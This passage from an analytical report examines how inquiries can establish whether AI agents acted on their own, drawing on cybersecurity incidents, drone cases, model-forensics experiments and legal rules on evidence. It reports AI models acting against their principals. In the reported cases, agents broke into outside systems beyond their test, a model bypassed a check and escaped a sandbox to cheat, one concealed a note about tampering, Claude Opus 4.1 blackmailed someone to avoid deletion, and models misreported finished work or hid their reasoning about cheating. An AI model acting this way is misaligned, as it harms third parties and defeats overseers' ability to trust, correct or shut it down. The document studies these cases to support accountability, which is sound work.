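METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic as well. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth. The agreement covers all four, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. METR does not appear to have published any findings as of mid-November.

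It did publish another assessment of Anthropic in October, which readers could easily mistake for the incident investigation. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing, but it had the right to veto publication entirely, which is more control than OpenAI had under its redaction terms. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

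The agreement with METR was useful before METR had reported anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing runs included the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

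Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is a small test of the search, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of incident.

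Anthropic could also question the model responsible for the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Wijk and colleagues could not question OpenAI's prototype. During the original run, the model considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks that its target might belong to an unrelated organisation. When Anthropic asked about the target afterwards, the model said 79 per cent of the time that somebody had built it for the exercise. The rest of the time, it said the machine was real but still part of the exercise. These answers fit the transcript, but they show how the model responds to questions now and can't replace a record of what it considered during the attack.

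### What European law would have preserved

OpenAI and Anthropic had these records because they had chosen to keep them. The European Union's AI Act makes some record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the articles most relevant to investigations:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
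- Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Even if they had been in force in July 2026, they probably would not have secured any records in the Hugging Face case. A hacking test is not one of the listed high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The main model was a research model running inside OpenAI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. That duty might have covered GPT-5.6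 Sol, but it does not specify which logs developers must keep or for how long.

The six-month minimum would also be too short for some incidents. It would have been enough for the June Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered in August. But Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company didn't find the transcripts until August. If it had deleted them after six months, it might never have learnt of the incident. A longer minimum would help, as would a rule against deleting related logs once an incident is discovered.

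The Act also does not require a provider to keep an agent's reasoning text or a copy of the weights. Two years after an incident, an investigator might find detailed documents about how a system was supposed to work but no record of what it did.

Article 73 gives some protection to the system itself. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This would help the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case only if the developer updated the model while investigating. The rule might not cover a routine update, and it would not cover one made before the developer knew anything had gone wrong.

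## Showing that a machine acted without human direction

Server logs can show which commands ran on a victim's computer, but usually not whether a person or a program chose them. A stolen password works the same way for a hacker and for an AI agent, and an armed drone does the same damage whether a soldier or its own software steers it. Autonomy is much harder to prove than damage because the evidence for it is in the machine's software, settings and instructions, which normally stay with the party that launched it.

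People also mean different things by "autonomous". A person might choose a machine's goal, pick its target, approve each act, or only keep the power to stop it. If a hacker tells an agent to rob a particular bank and then leaves it to work alone, the agent is still following his orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to take a test, and nobody had told them to attack that company. "Autonomous" could describe both cases, so investigators need to say which decision they think the machine made.

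### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya. In one paragraph, the panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated near Tripoli a year earlier. Its example of an autonomous system was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives into its target. The panel added that these systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone had attacked soldiers on its own, which "if confirmed" would probably be the first known case of its kind.

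The panel's wording was less definite. The "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the troops, and the remark about programming describes what the drones could do, not what they did that day. It is also unclear whether the drones hurt anyone. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but this seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence missile systems. A press report in the AI Incident Database noted that the panel did not say whether there were casualties, and that the UN declined to comment.

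Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's text alongside an article from the technology site The Verge, in which two specialists read the text differently. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at a University of Maryland terrorism consortium according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, thought the text "heavily implies" that machine learning played a part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said nobody knew whether it had. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

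McDonald's reading is safer, and Kallenborn himself gave the best reason for it: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Wreckage can prove that the drone was there, but it isn't evidence either way about autonomy (its likelihood ratio is 1). Statements from the manufacturer, STM, don't help much either, because it had a commercial reason for each. It advertised that the drone's machine learning could respond to vehicles and people, but after the panel's report its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

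Better evidence would have been a log from the operator's console, an intact drone that had stored its settings, or a radio recording showing that no control signal reached the drone during the attack. Even a recording with no control signal would not rule out that the operator had picked the target before the link went down. The panel's paragraph includes none of this evidence. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, from a law blog at the US military academy, calls the episode "a possible use" of autonomous weapons, which is the strongest claim the evidence supports.

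### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission to strike, and that after its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

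The society published Hamilton's remarks, and newspapers around the world repeated them. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the Air Force had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton was a senior official speaking about his own field, with no obvious motive to embarrass the Air Force. His story was full of detail, but he gave no date, contractor or program name that anyone could check. A real simulation would have left code and computing records, and colleagues would have remembered it, but no such evidence seems to have surfaced. The outcome's plausibility is weak evidence for the story, because it also made the story easier to invent. A reporter who asked who had run the simulation,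 and when, might have discovered the mistake before publishing.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

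By this account, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Anthropic therefore described a highly automated campaign under human direction, not a model that decided by itself to spy.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured the work. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and people make six decisions, AI accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total, even though those six decisions turned the actions into an attack. Anthropic could also see only what passed through its own service, so any work the hackers did elsewhere would be missing from its count, making the AI's share look too large.

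Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler, another researcher, doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so reliably when the models often frustrated everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude had sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work.

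The next day, Anthropic corrected one figure, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the news site CyberScoop that building the attack system had taken a lot of human work. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it does not appear to have published the indicators.

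The critics' demand for indicators was reasonable, because these would help others confirm that the break-ins happened and who was behind them. But they would be little help in judging autonomy, since a server records the same command whether Claude or a person sends it. High speed is some evidence of automation, although ordinary scripts are fast too. The best evidence is the hackers' conversations with Claude, which Anthropic holds. An outside reviewer could take a random sample, count the human messages and read the instructions in them. Anthropic's claim that hackers misused Claude is credible because the admission is embarrassing, even though it also makes Claude look capable. But outsiders still have only the company's word for the percentage of the work that Claude did without human direction.

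### Testing rival explanations

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about why. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the internet during a test and found and read the answers. Frontier Security, the company running the test, blamed the model's missing safeguards, while the UK's AI Security Institute blamed how the company had configured the test. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so other researchers can repeat the test with the configuration corrected.

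Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something, and its main method is to change the circumstances and run the model again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers in this new field, calls a harmful act misalignment if the model knew the act violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm.

After an attack, an inquiry might consider four explanations. The agent might have misunderstood its task. The task might have been impossible to complete by legitimate means. The user or someone else might have given the agent an instruction that led to the attack. Ezell and colleagues describe prompt injections, in which an outsider hides commands in a web page or email that the agent reads. Finally, the agent might have pursued an aim that it knew its user would reject.

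*Model Incrimination* (2026) tested this approach in six staged settings. In its method, investigators first read the model's reasoning text to form hypotheses, then change the prompt or the surroundings in ways that should alter the behaviour if a hypothesis is right. Since nobody knows the true motive, they look for several independent experiments whose results agree.

One of the paper's cases, which the post describes in more detail, involves Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to some software and then save its work. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning text often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

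The researchers reduced the number of errors to find out whether the model was avoiding effort, and the workarounds became rarer. They also asked it what someone in that position should do, and it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. They then let it choose between a narrow review that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it, to test whether it would hide what it had done. It never chose the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model took shortcuts to save effort but found no substantial evidence that it knew the user would object. They warn that it might have recognised the test or been unable to plan a cover-up.

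*Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, describes similar experiments. In one, a model taking a maths test found a note saying that a previous copy of itself had made the questions too easy, to keep the developers from using the model in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked the model whether it had seen anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 concealed the note in 46.9 per cent of runs. When the note said that a whistleblowing employee had tampered with the test, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent. Opposition to weapons cannot explain this difference, because both notes gave the same reason for the tampering.

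R1 often wrote in its reasoning that it should act consistently with its earlier copy. When the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier copy as R1 was reasoning, concealment fell to 33 per cent, so those sentences were part of the cause. To check whether R1 had failed to realise that the question covered the note, they also ran a version in which the earlier copy had tampered for fun. R1 concealed the note in only one of those 86 runs.

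Another experiment shows how testing one factor at a time can mislead. Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files revealed that it helped Myanmar's government track an ethnic minority. The model added a warning for investors in 65 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 35 per cent when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3 per cent when they removed several factors together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference on its own, so an investigator who tested only that change would have wrongly concluded that the country did not matter. Once the researchers had removed the other main reasons to warn investors, the same change lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent.

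These methods can also show that an instruction contributed to an act it did not order. The post cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1, facing deletion, blackmailed someone in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent when the researchers removed one line telling the model to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, but most of the blackmail depended on that line. An inquiry that reported only that the model had acted without instructions would miss the line's effect.

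The post lists ten alarming behaviours that had more innocent explanations. Its writers chose the cases to make that point, so the list does not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Some of the explanations are also open to doubt. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking often copied the answers to practice questions into its work, but stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The researchers concluded that it had shown poor judgement and was not trying to cheat. But having to write this down could also have suggested to the model that someone was checking, and a model that cheats only when unobserved would stop too.

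A successful rerun can therefore make one explanation more likely without proving it. Suppose an inquiry initially considers misunderstanding and deliberate disregard of a limit equally likely. It reruns the agent with a clear ban on touching outside systems, and the attacks stop. The chance of that result might be 80 per cent if the agent had misunderstood, and 40 per cent if it had disregarded an unstated limit, since such an agent might still obey an explicit rule or recognise a test. The result is twice as likely if the agent had misunderstood, so the probability of misunderstanding rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

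### Tests that need the missing model

| Test | What it needs | If the model is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Look for an order to attack | The prompts and everything the agent read | Still possible |
| Read the reasoning text | The transcript | Still possible |
| Change one circumstance and run the agent again | The model, prompts, files and tools | Impossible |
| Restart the run partway through to find the decisive step | The same, plus the state of the files at that point | Impossible |
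| Question the model about the act | The model | Impossible |
| Look inside the model for signs of what it represented | The weights | Impossible |

Once the model is lost, investigators can no longer change a possible cause and see whether the behaviour changes. The surviving records can show what the agent read and wrote, but not what it would have done if one line had been different.

A model kept private is a much smaller obstacle. Aditya and Gerson relied only on what their models wrote and did, so OpenAI could allow many of the same tests on the Hugging Face prototype without giving anyone a copy of the weights. They chose models with public weights partly because developers of closed models permit fewer methods.

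To rerun the incident, an investigator needs more than the model: at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. If the agent used live websites, another AI model may have to imitate their replies. Anthropic warns that its own simulated deployments are never perfect replicas and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Because a model's output is partly random, investigators also have to compare how often the behaviour occurs over many runs, and those rates cannot explain exactly why one run went as it did.

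### What can stand in for the model

Testing a sibling or successor model can show whether the circumstances were enough to produce the act. If several related models attack an outside server when given the same impossible task, there is less reason to think a person ordered the attack. But the inquiry would not learn why the missing model attacked, because models react differently to the same situation. When the note about the maths test named a whistleblower instead of an earlier copy, R1's rate of concealment fell to a sixth, while other models' rates fell by half at most. With the fundraising email, Kimi K2.5 warned investors in most runs, and DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

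Those models came from different developers or generations, so a model closely related to the missing one would probably be a better guide. But good behaviour from a successor would still be weak evidence that the missing model behaved well, because the developer might have trained the fault out after the incident.

An inquiry should also check that it has received the substitute it asked for. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (Isadora White and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for identifying agents from ordinary conversations with them. The method scored 0.768 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and 0.943 when it pooled 50 conversations from each agent. Saved conversations with the original could therefore help an inquiry detect a swap, but a match could not explain the agent's behaviour.

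Stored reasoning text is most useful for showing what an agent had taken into account. If an agent writes that a server is outside its task just before attacking the server, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. But a lack of stated bad intent proves much less. *Why do models task game?*, a study of models that pretend to have finished their work, found that the reasoning before a misleading report often contained no plan to deceive. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." Yuan (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity and found signs of errors that its written reasoning did not reveal.

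Training can make a model's written reasoning even less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that models penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide that reasoning while continuing to cheat. Investigators should therefore find out whether the developer trained the missing model this way. They can check the training records even after someone has deleted the weights.

The model's own explanations are not reliable either. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify changing the fundraising email, it mentioned protecting investors in every case and ethical concerns in 84 per cent. But removing the ethical content had a much larger effect on its behaviour than removing the risk to investors. An explanation in a transcript can suggest what to test, but nobody can run that test without the model.

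An order in the agent's prompts is strong evidence that someone directed the act. If the prompts contain no order, investigators have to make sure they have everything the agent read, including the system prompt, web pages, emails, stored memories and messages from other agents. A complete set without an order would rule out a direct instruction during the run, but milder wording in that material could still have encouraged the act, as in the blackmail experiment, or training could have taught the agent to behave that way.

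### Sealed records of human control

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for limits on military robots, approached the problem from the other side. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they argued that it is virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, because switching to one could be as simple as changing a setting. They proposed that states should instead keep evidence that a person had ordered each attack:

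1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator gives the command to attack, a tamper-resistant device stores a digital fingerprint of that record and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. The state keeps the record, while inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the fingerprints.
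4. A second glass box on the weapon logs the time of firing and receives the fingerprint from the console.
5. After a suspicious attack, the treaty organisation asks the state for the record and compares it with the stored fingerprint.

If someone had altered the record, the fingerprints would not match. The command must also come before the firing. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the operation, so a state would have to open its records only when evidence raised a suspicion. If a state had accepted a duty to keep a record but could not produce a matching one, the inquiry would have reason to draw an adverse inference.

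Gubrud and Altmann called the scheme a conceptual sketch and acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An officer could lend someone his key, for example. Proving that the person exercised judgement is harder still. They wanted commanders to identify targets without relying on a machine's assessment, but a video of a hand pressing a button looks much the same whether the person studied the target for ten minutes or approved whatever the software suggested. Gubrud and Altmann would also allow exceptions for some defensive systems that must react faster than people can, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

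The scheme would have been little use in Libya. A Kargu-2 destroys itself on impact and would probably destroy the glass box it carried, leaving only the console's record. The scheme also depends on states registering their weapons, but the Libyan drones arrived despite a UN arms embargo, so whoever supplied them was unlikely to invite inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, along with inspections and national intelligence, would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Their argument is more plausible for a large weapons programme than for a few cheap drones with altered software.

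Sealed records would be harder to use for AI agents than for autonomous weapons. A state accused of using an autonomous weapon needs only one genuine record to show that a person gave the order. But if a developer is accused of ordering a break-in, it may need to show that nobody gave the order, so its records would have to cover every channel through which a person could have instructed the agent.

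## Powers to compel evidence and procedures for hearing it in secret

The developer usually holds the records that show who instructed an agent. An oversight body that cannot demand them has to accept whatever the developer offers. Once it has them, it must decide who else may read them, because a transcript may contain a working method of attack or a trade secret. The secret may leak if every party reads the transcript, but restricting it to the judge excludes the people most likely to spot a mistake.

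### A judge reading alone

The simplest compromise is private inspection, which lawyers call *in camera* review. The party that objects to producing a document gives it to the judge, with an explanation of the harm that disclosure would do. The judge reads both without the other side present and decides whether the party must produce all of the document, part of it or none.

A judge reviewing evidence alone can manage a ten-page memo, but no judge could read in full the transcripts of an incident like the Hugging Face attack. A US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert to help read them, but the expert would still hear only one side. In the Medicare dispute, for example, a judge reading alone would have had no reason to suspect that the file names Albanese mentioned might be in the portal's public code.

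### The air-crash report in United States v. Reynolds

In its leading decision on state secrets, the US Supreme Court accepted a claim of secrecy without reading the document.

On 6 October 1948 an engine of an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire over Waycross, Georgia. The bomber was testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died in the crash, including three civilian observers, whose widows sued the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

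The Air Force refused. Its secretary filed a formal claim of privilege, and its chief lawyer swore that producing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors instead. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show the documents to him alone, so he could check them for secrets. When it refused that too, he treated negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed.

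In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson set out a procedure that American courts still follow. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The court then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and it examines the claim more closely if the other party badly needs the evidence. If the circumstances alone satisfy the judge that the danger exists, he should not insist on reading the document, even in private. If military secrets are at stake, no amount of need overcomes the privilege.

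Vinson thought the danger was plausible because the flight was testing secret equipment. He also thought the widows could have questioned the survivors. The second point is weak, because a crew member could describe the fire but might know little about the bomber's maintenance. The widows settled for $170,000.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through the internet in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and that the aircraft had been unsafe to fly as a result.

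The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in *Herring v. United States* (2005). Because courts protect settled judgments, the families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the judges. They argued that the Air Force had lied when it swore that the report contained secrets. The appeals court found that they had not proved a lie, because the sworn statements could reasonably and truthfully have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 itself worked, whatever it said about the equipment on board.

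*Herring* decided whether the government had committed fraud, not whether the secrecy was necessary. The Air Force might well have claimed privilege over a report that was merely embarrassing, so the claim was weak evidence that the report contained secrets, and a judge could have found out whether it did by reading it.

Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but it can do so in a lawsuit between private parties. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. The government intervened and claimed the privilege, and an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. An AI developer might benefit from a similar intervention if an intelligence agency used its model. Without the government's help, the developer can only claim trade secrecy, which a court can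 weigh against the other side's need for the evidence.

### Source code in a locked room

American courts usually protect trade secrets with a protective order, which lets the other side see the material but restricts what it does with it. Orders covering source code, the text that programmers write, tend to have similar terms:

1. The owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, often in its lawyers' office.
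2. The other side names its experts in advance, and the owner can object to them, for instance because they work for a competitor.
3. The experts read the code under supervision. They can take notes but cannot copy the code, and the owner prints only limited extracts.
4. Lawyers file those extracts under seal, and the public gets a redacted version of the argument.

The terms can be strict enough to make the inspection useless. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. They relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates a likelihood ratio for whether a person's DNA is part of a mixed sample. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, but wanted him to accept liability of $1 million if anything leaked. The program had about 170,000 lines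 of code, and Cybergenetics estimated that reading them all at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

The trial judge refused to order better access, but the appeals court reversed him. It noted that experts examining similar programs had found faults that earlier testing missed. In New York, for example, a defence expert had found that the city's own DNA program discarded data in an undisclosed step. The court told judges to consider the reasons for a request, including any expert support, how specific it is, what protections are available and any other relevant circumstances. It then ordered access to the program in the case before it, under a protective order. A California court had refused another defendant the same program's code in 2015, so the result may depend on where the trial takes place.

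*Pickett* is a useful precedent for examining the software that developers use to search their own records. If a court had to rely on the result of Anthropic's search for incidents, an expert could read the search code and the instructions to the reviewing model, and look for kinds of break-in that the search would miss. The expert would also have to run the model, because its weights are only numbers and reading them would reveal very little.

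### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts can decide a case partly on evidence that one party never sees. The older method, public interest immunity, removes secret material from the case, so neither side can rely on it. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), former Guantánamo detainees sued British agencies for alleged complicity in their mistreatment. The Supreme Court held that judges had no power to create a closed procedure for such claims, and Parliament created one in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

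The Act covers civil cases in the higher courts. The procedure normally runs as follows:

1. The government or a party asks the court to allow a closed procedure. The court must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that the procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests but is not responsible to that party as a client.
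3. The holder of the material applies to withhold particular documents. The judge must agree if disclosure would damage national security, but must also consider ordering a harmless summary.
4. The special advocate argues for more disclosure and cross-examines witnesses at the closed hearing.
5. The judge gives an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that only cleared readers may see.

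The judge must keep the decision to use the procedure under review and can revoke it.

The Act allows material to be withheld only on national security grounds, so a developer could not use it to protect a trade secret. English courts usually protect trade secrets with a confidentiality ring, which limits access to named people. But the government could plausibly argue that transcripts of a model breaking into computers could be withheld under the Act because they would help attackers. The Act does not apply to criminal trials, so prosecutors could not use it to convict an engineer on transcripts she had never seen.

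### How much the excluded party must learn

*A v United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. A special tribunal had reviewed their detention with the help of special advocates. The European Court of Human Rights held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to instruct his special advocate effectively. The sources could stay secret if the allegation was precise. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him. The court found that Britain had violated the right of four of the men to challenge their detention, because they had heard only general assertions or had not learnt of the evidence linking money they had raised to terrorism.

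Telling an engineer only that "staff directed an attack" would be too vague to meet this test. If an inquiry told her that her account had started an agent at 2.15am on 9 July, she could check where she had been at that time. She might be entitled to less detail if her liberty were not at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court let the government withhold even a summary of its secret evidence from an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance.

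The EU's Court of Justice set a separate limit in *Commission v Kadi* (2013). The United Nations had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU had frozen his assets. The court held that an authority cannot keep its evidence secret from the judges. If the judges find no good reason to withhold evidence from the person concerned, and the authority still refuses to disclose it, they must decide the case without it. If there is a good reason, they may consider the evidence but must take into account that the person could not respond to it.

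The court also required at least one of the authority's reasons to be specific and have a solid factual basis. Kadi won because the EU had produced no evidence for its allegations about him. One allegation, that he had owned Albanian companies that passed money to extremists, also left out the companies' names, the dates and the extremists' identities.

*Kadi II* protects people against whom an authority uses secret evidence. It would have done little to help the widows in *Reynolds*, who needed the secret document to prove their own case. A person who sues a developer over harm done by an AI agent is in the same position as the widows.

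### Testing evidence without instructions

A special advocate can talk freely to the excluded party until she receives the secret material. After that she needs the court's permission, and the government can object to what she wants to ask. She may not want to ask, because the question could reveal the evidence. Lord Kerr wrote in *Al Rawi* that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead". Most of Britain's special advocates opposed the government's plans for the 2013 Act. They complained, among other things, that they had no practical means of calling their own evidence.

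Supporters of the system can point to cases where it worked. In 2004 a Libyan detainee known as M won his release, and Lord Woolf, England's most senior judge, said the case showed that special advocates could help detainees obtain justice. Two years later, a special advocate noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport in two cases, which he could see because he was acting in both.

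He found that inconsistency by comparing the government's own documents, which he could do without instructions from the excluded party. In an AI case, a special advocate could similarly ask why a transcript ends early or whether an agent's reasoning matches the server logs, but she could not supply a fact that only the excluded party knows.

Telling a suspect about secret evidence gives her a chance to clear herself if she is innocent, and makes a finding against her more reliable if she cannot. Suppose an inquiry starts at even odds that an engineer ordered an attack, and a secret log shows that her account started the agent. The chance of such an entry might be 0.9 if she gave the order and 0.15 if she did not, since a colleague could have used her account. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the probability that she gave the order to 86 per cent. Now suppose the inquiry tells her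 about the entry, and two thirds of innocent engineers in her position could prove that somebody else had used the account. If she cannot prove this, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18, and the probability rises to 95 per cent.

A special advocate is a poor substitute for a specific summary of the secret evidence, although she can argue for one. In a case about AI, she would also need her own security-cleared technical expert, because few barristers could find a falsified command in a long transcript.

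### European powers over AI developers

These procedures govern evidence in court. A regulator that wants to investigate a developer before anyone sues needs powers of its own.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can also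 interview employees, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

The Commission sent its first requests in the last week of August. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not say which companies received them.

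It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be liable for a misleading answer. However, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request and makes no exception for simple ones, so a provider that ignored one would be taking a considerable risk.

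By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, but its powers may not cover the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face agents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the prototype.

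### Letters and subpoenas in the United States

On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and set a deadline of 1 October. CNA reports that he asked for documents on how the company handled rogue agents. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he also asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

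Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details regarding this primary model", MeriTalk reports. METR's agreement with OpenAI had allowed the redactions, but Congress was not a party to it. His complaint is fair, since nobody outside can judge whether a missing detail was dangerous or only embarrassing, but his letter could not force OpenAI to restore the details. A company spokesman answered press questions by pointing to OpenAI's own published report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Hawley.

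Members of the House had already asked OpenAI to provide internal incident logs by 24 August, and it provided some of them a week late. Representative Greg Casar then objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

A subpoena would be harder to put off. If a company defies one, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter to federal prosecutors, who answer to the president and may decline to act. Committees do not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold documents, and the Constitution protects members who reveal secrets during legislative work. A company would therefore have good reason to offer a private viewing before a committee votes. A committee could also subpoena METR for the unredacted version of its report, if METR kept it.

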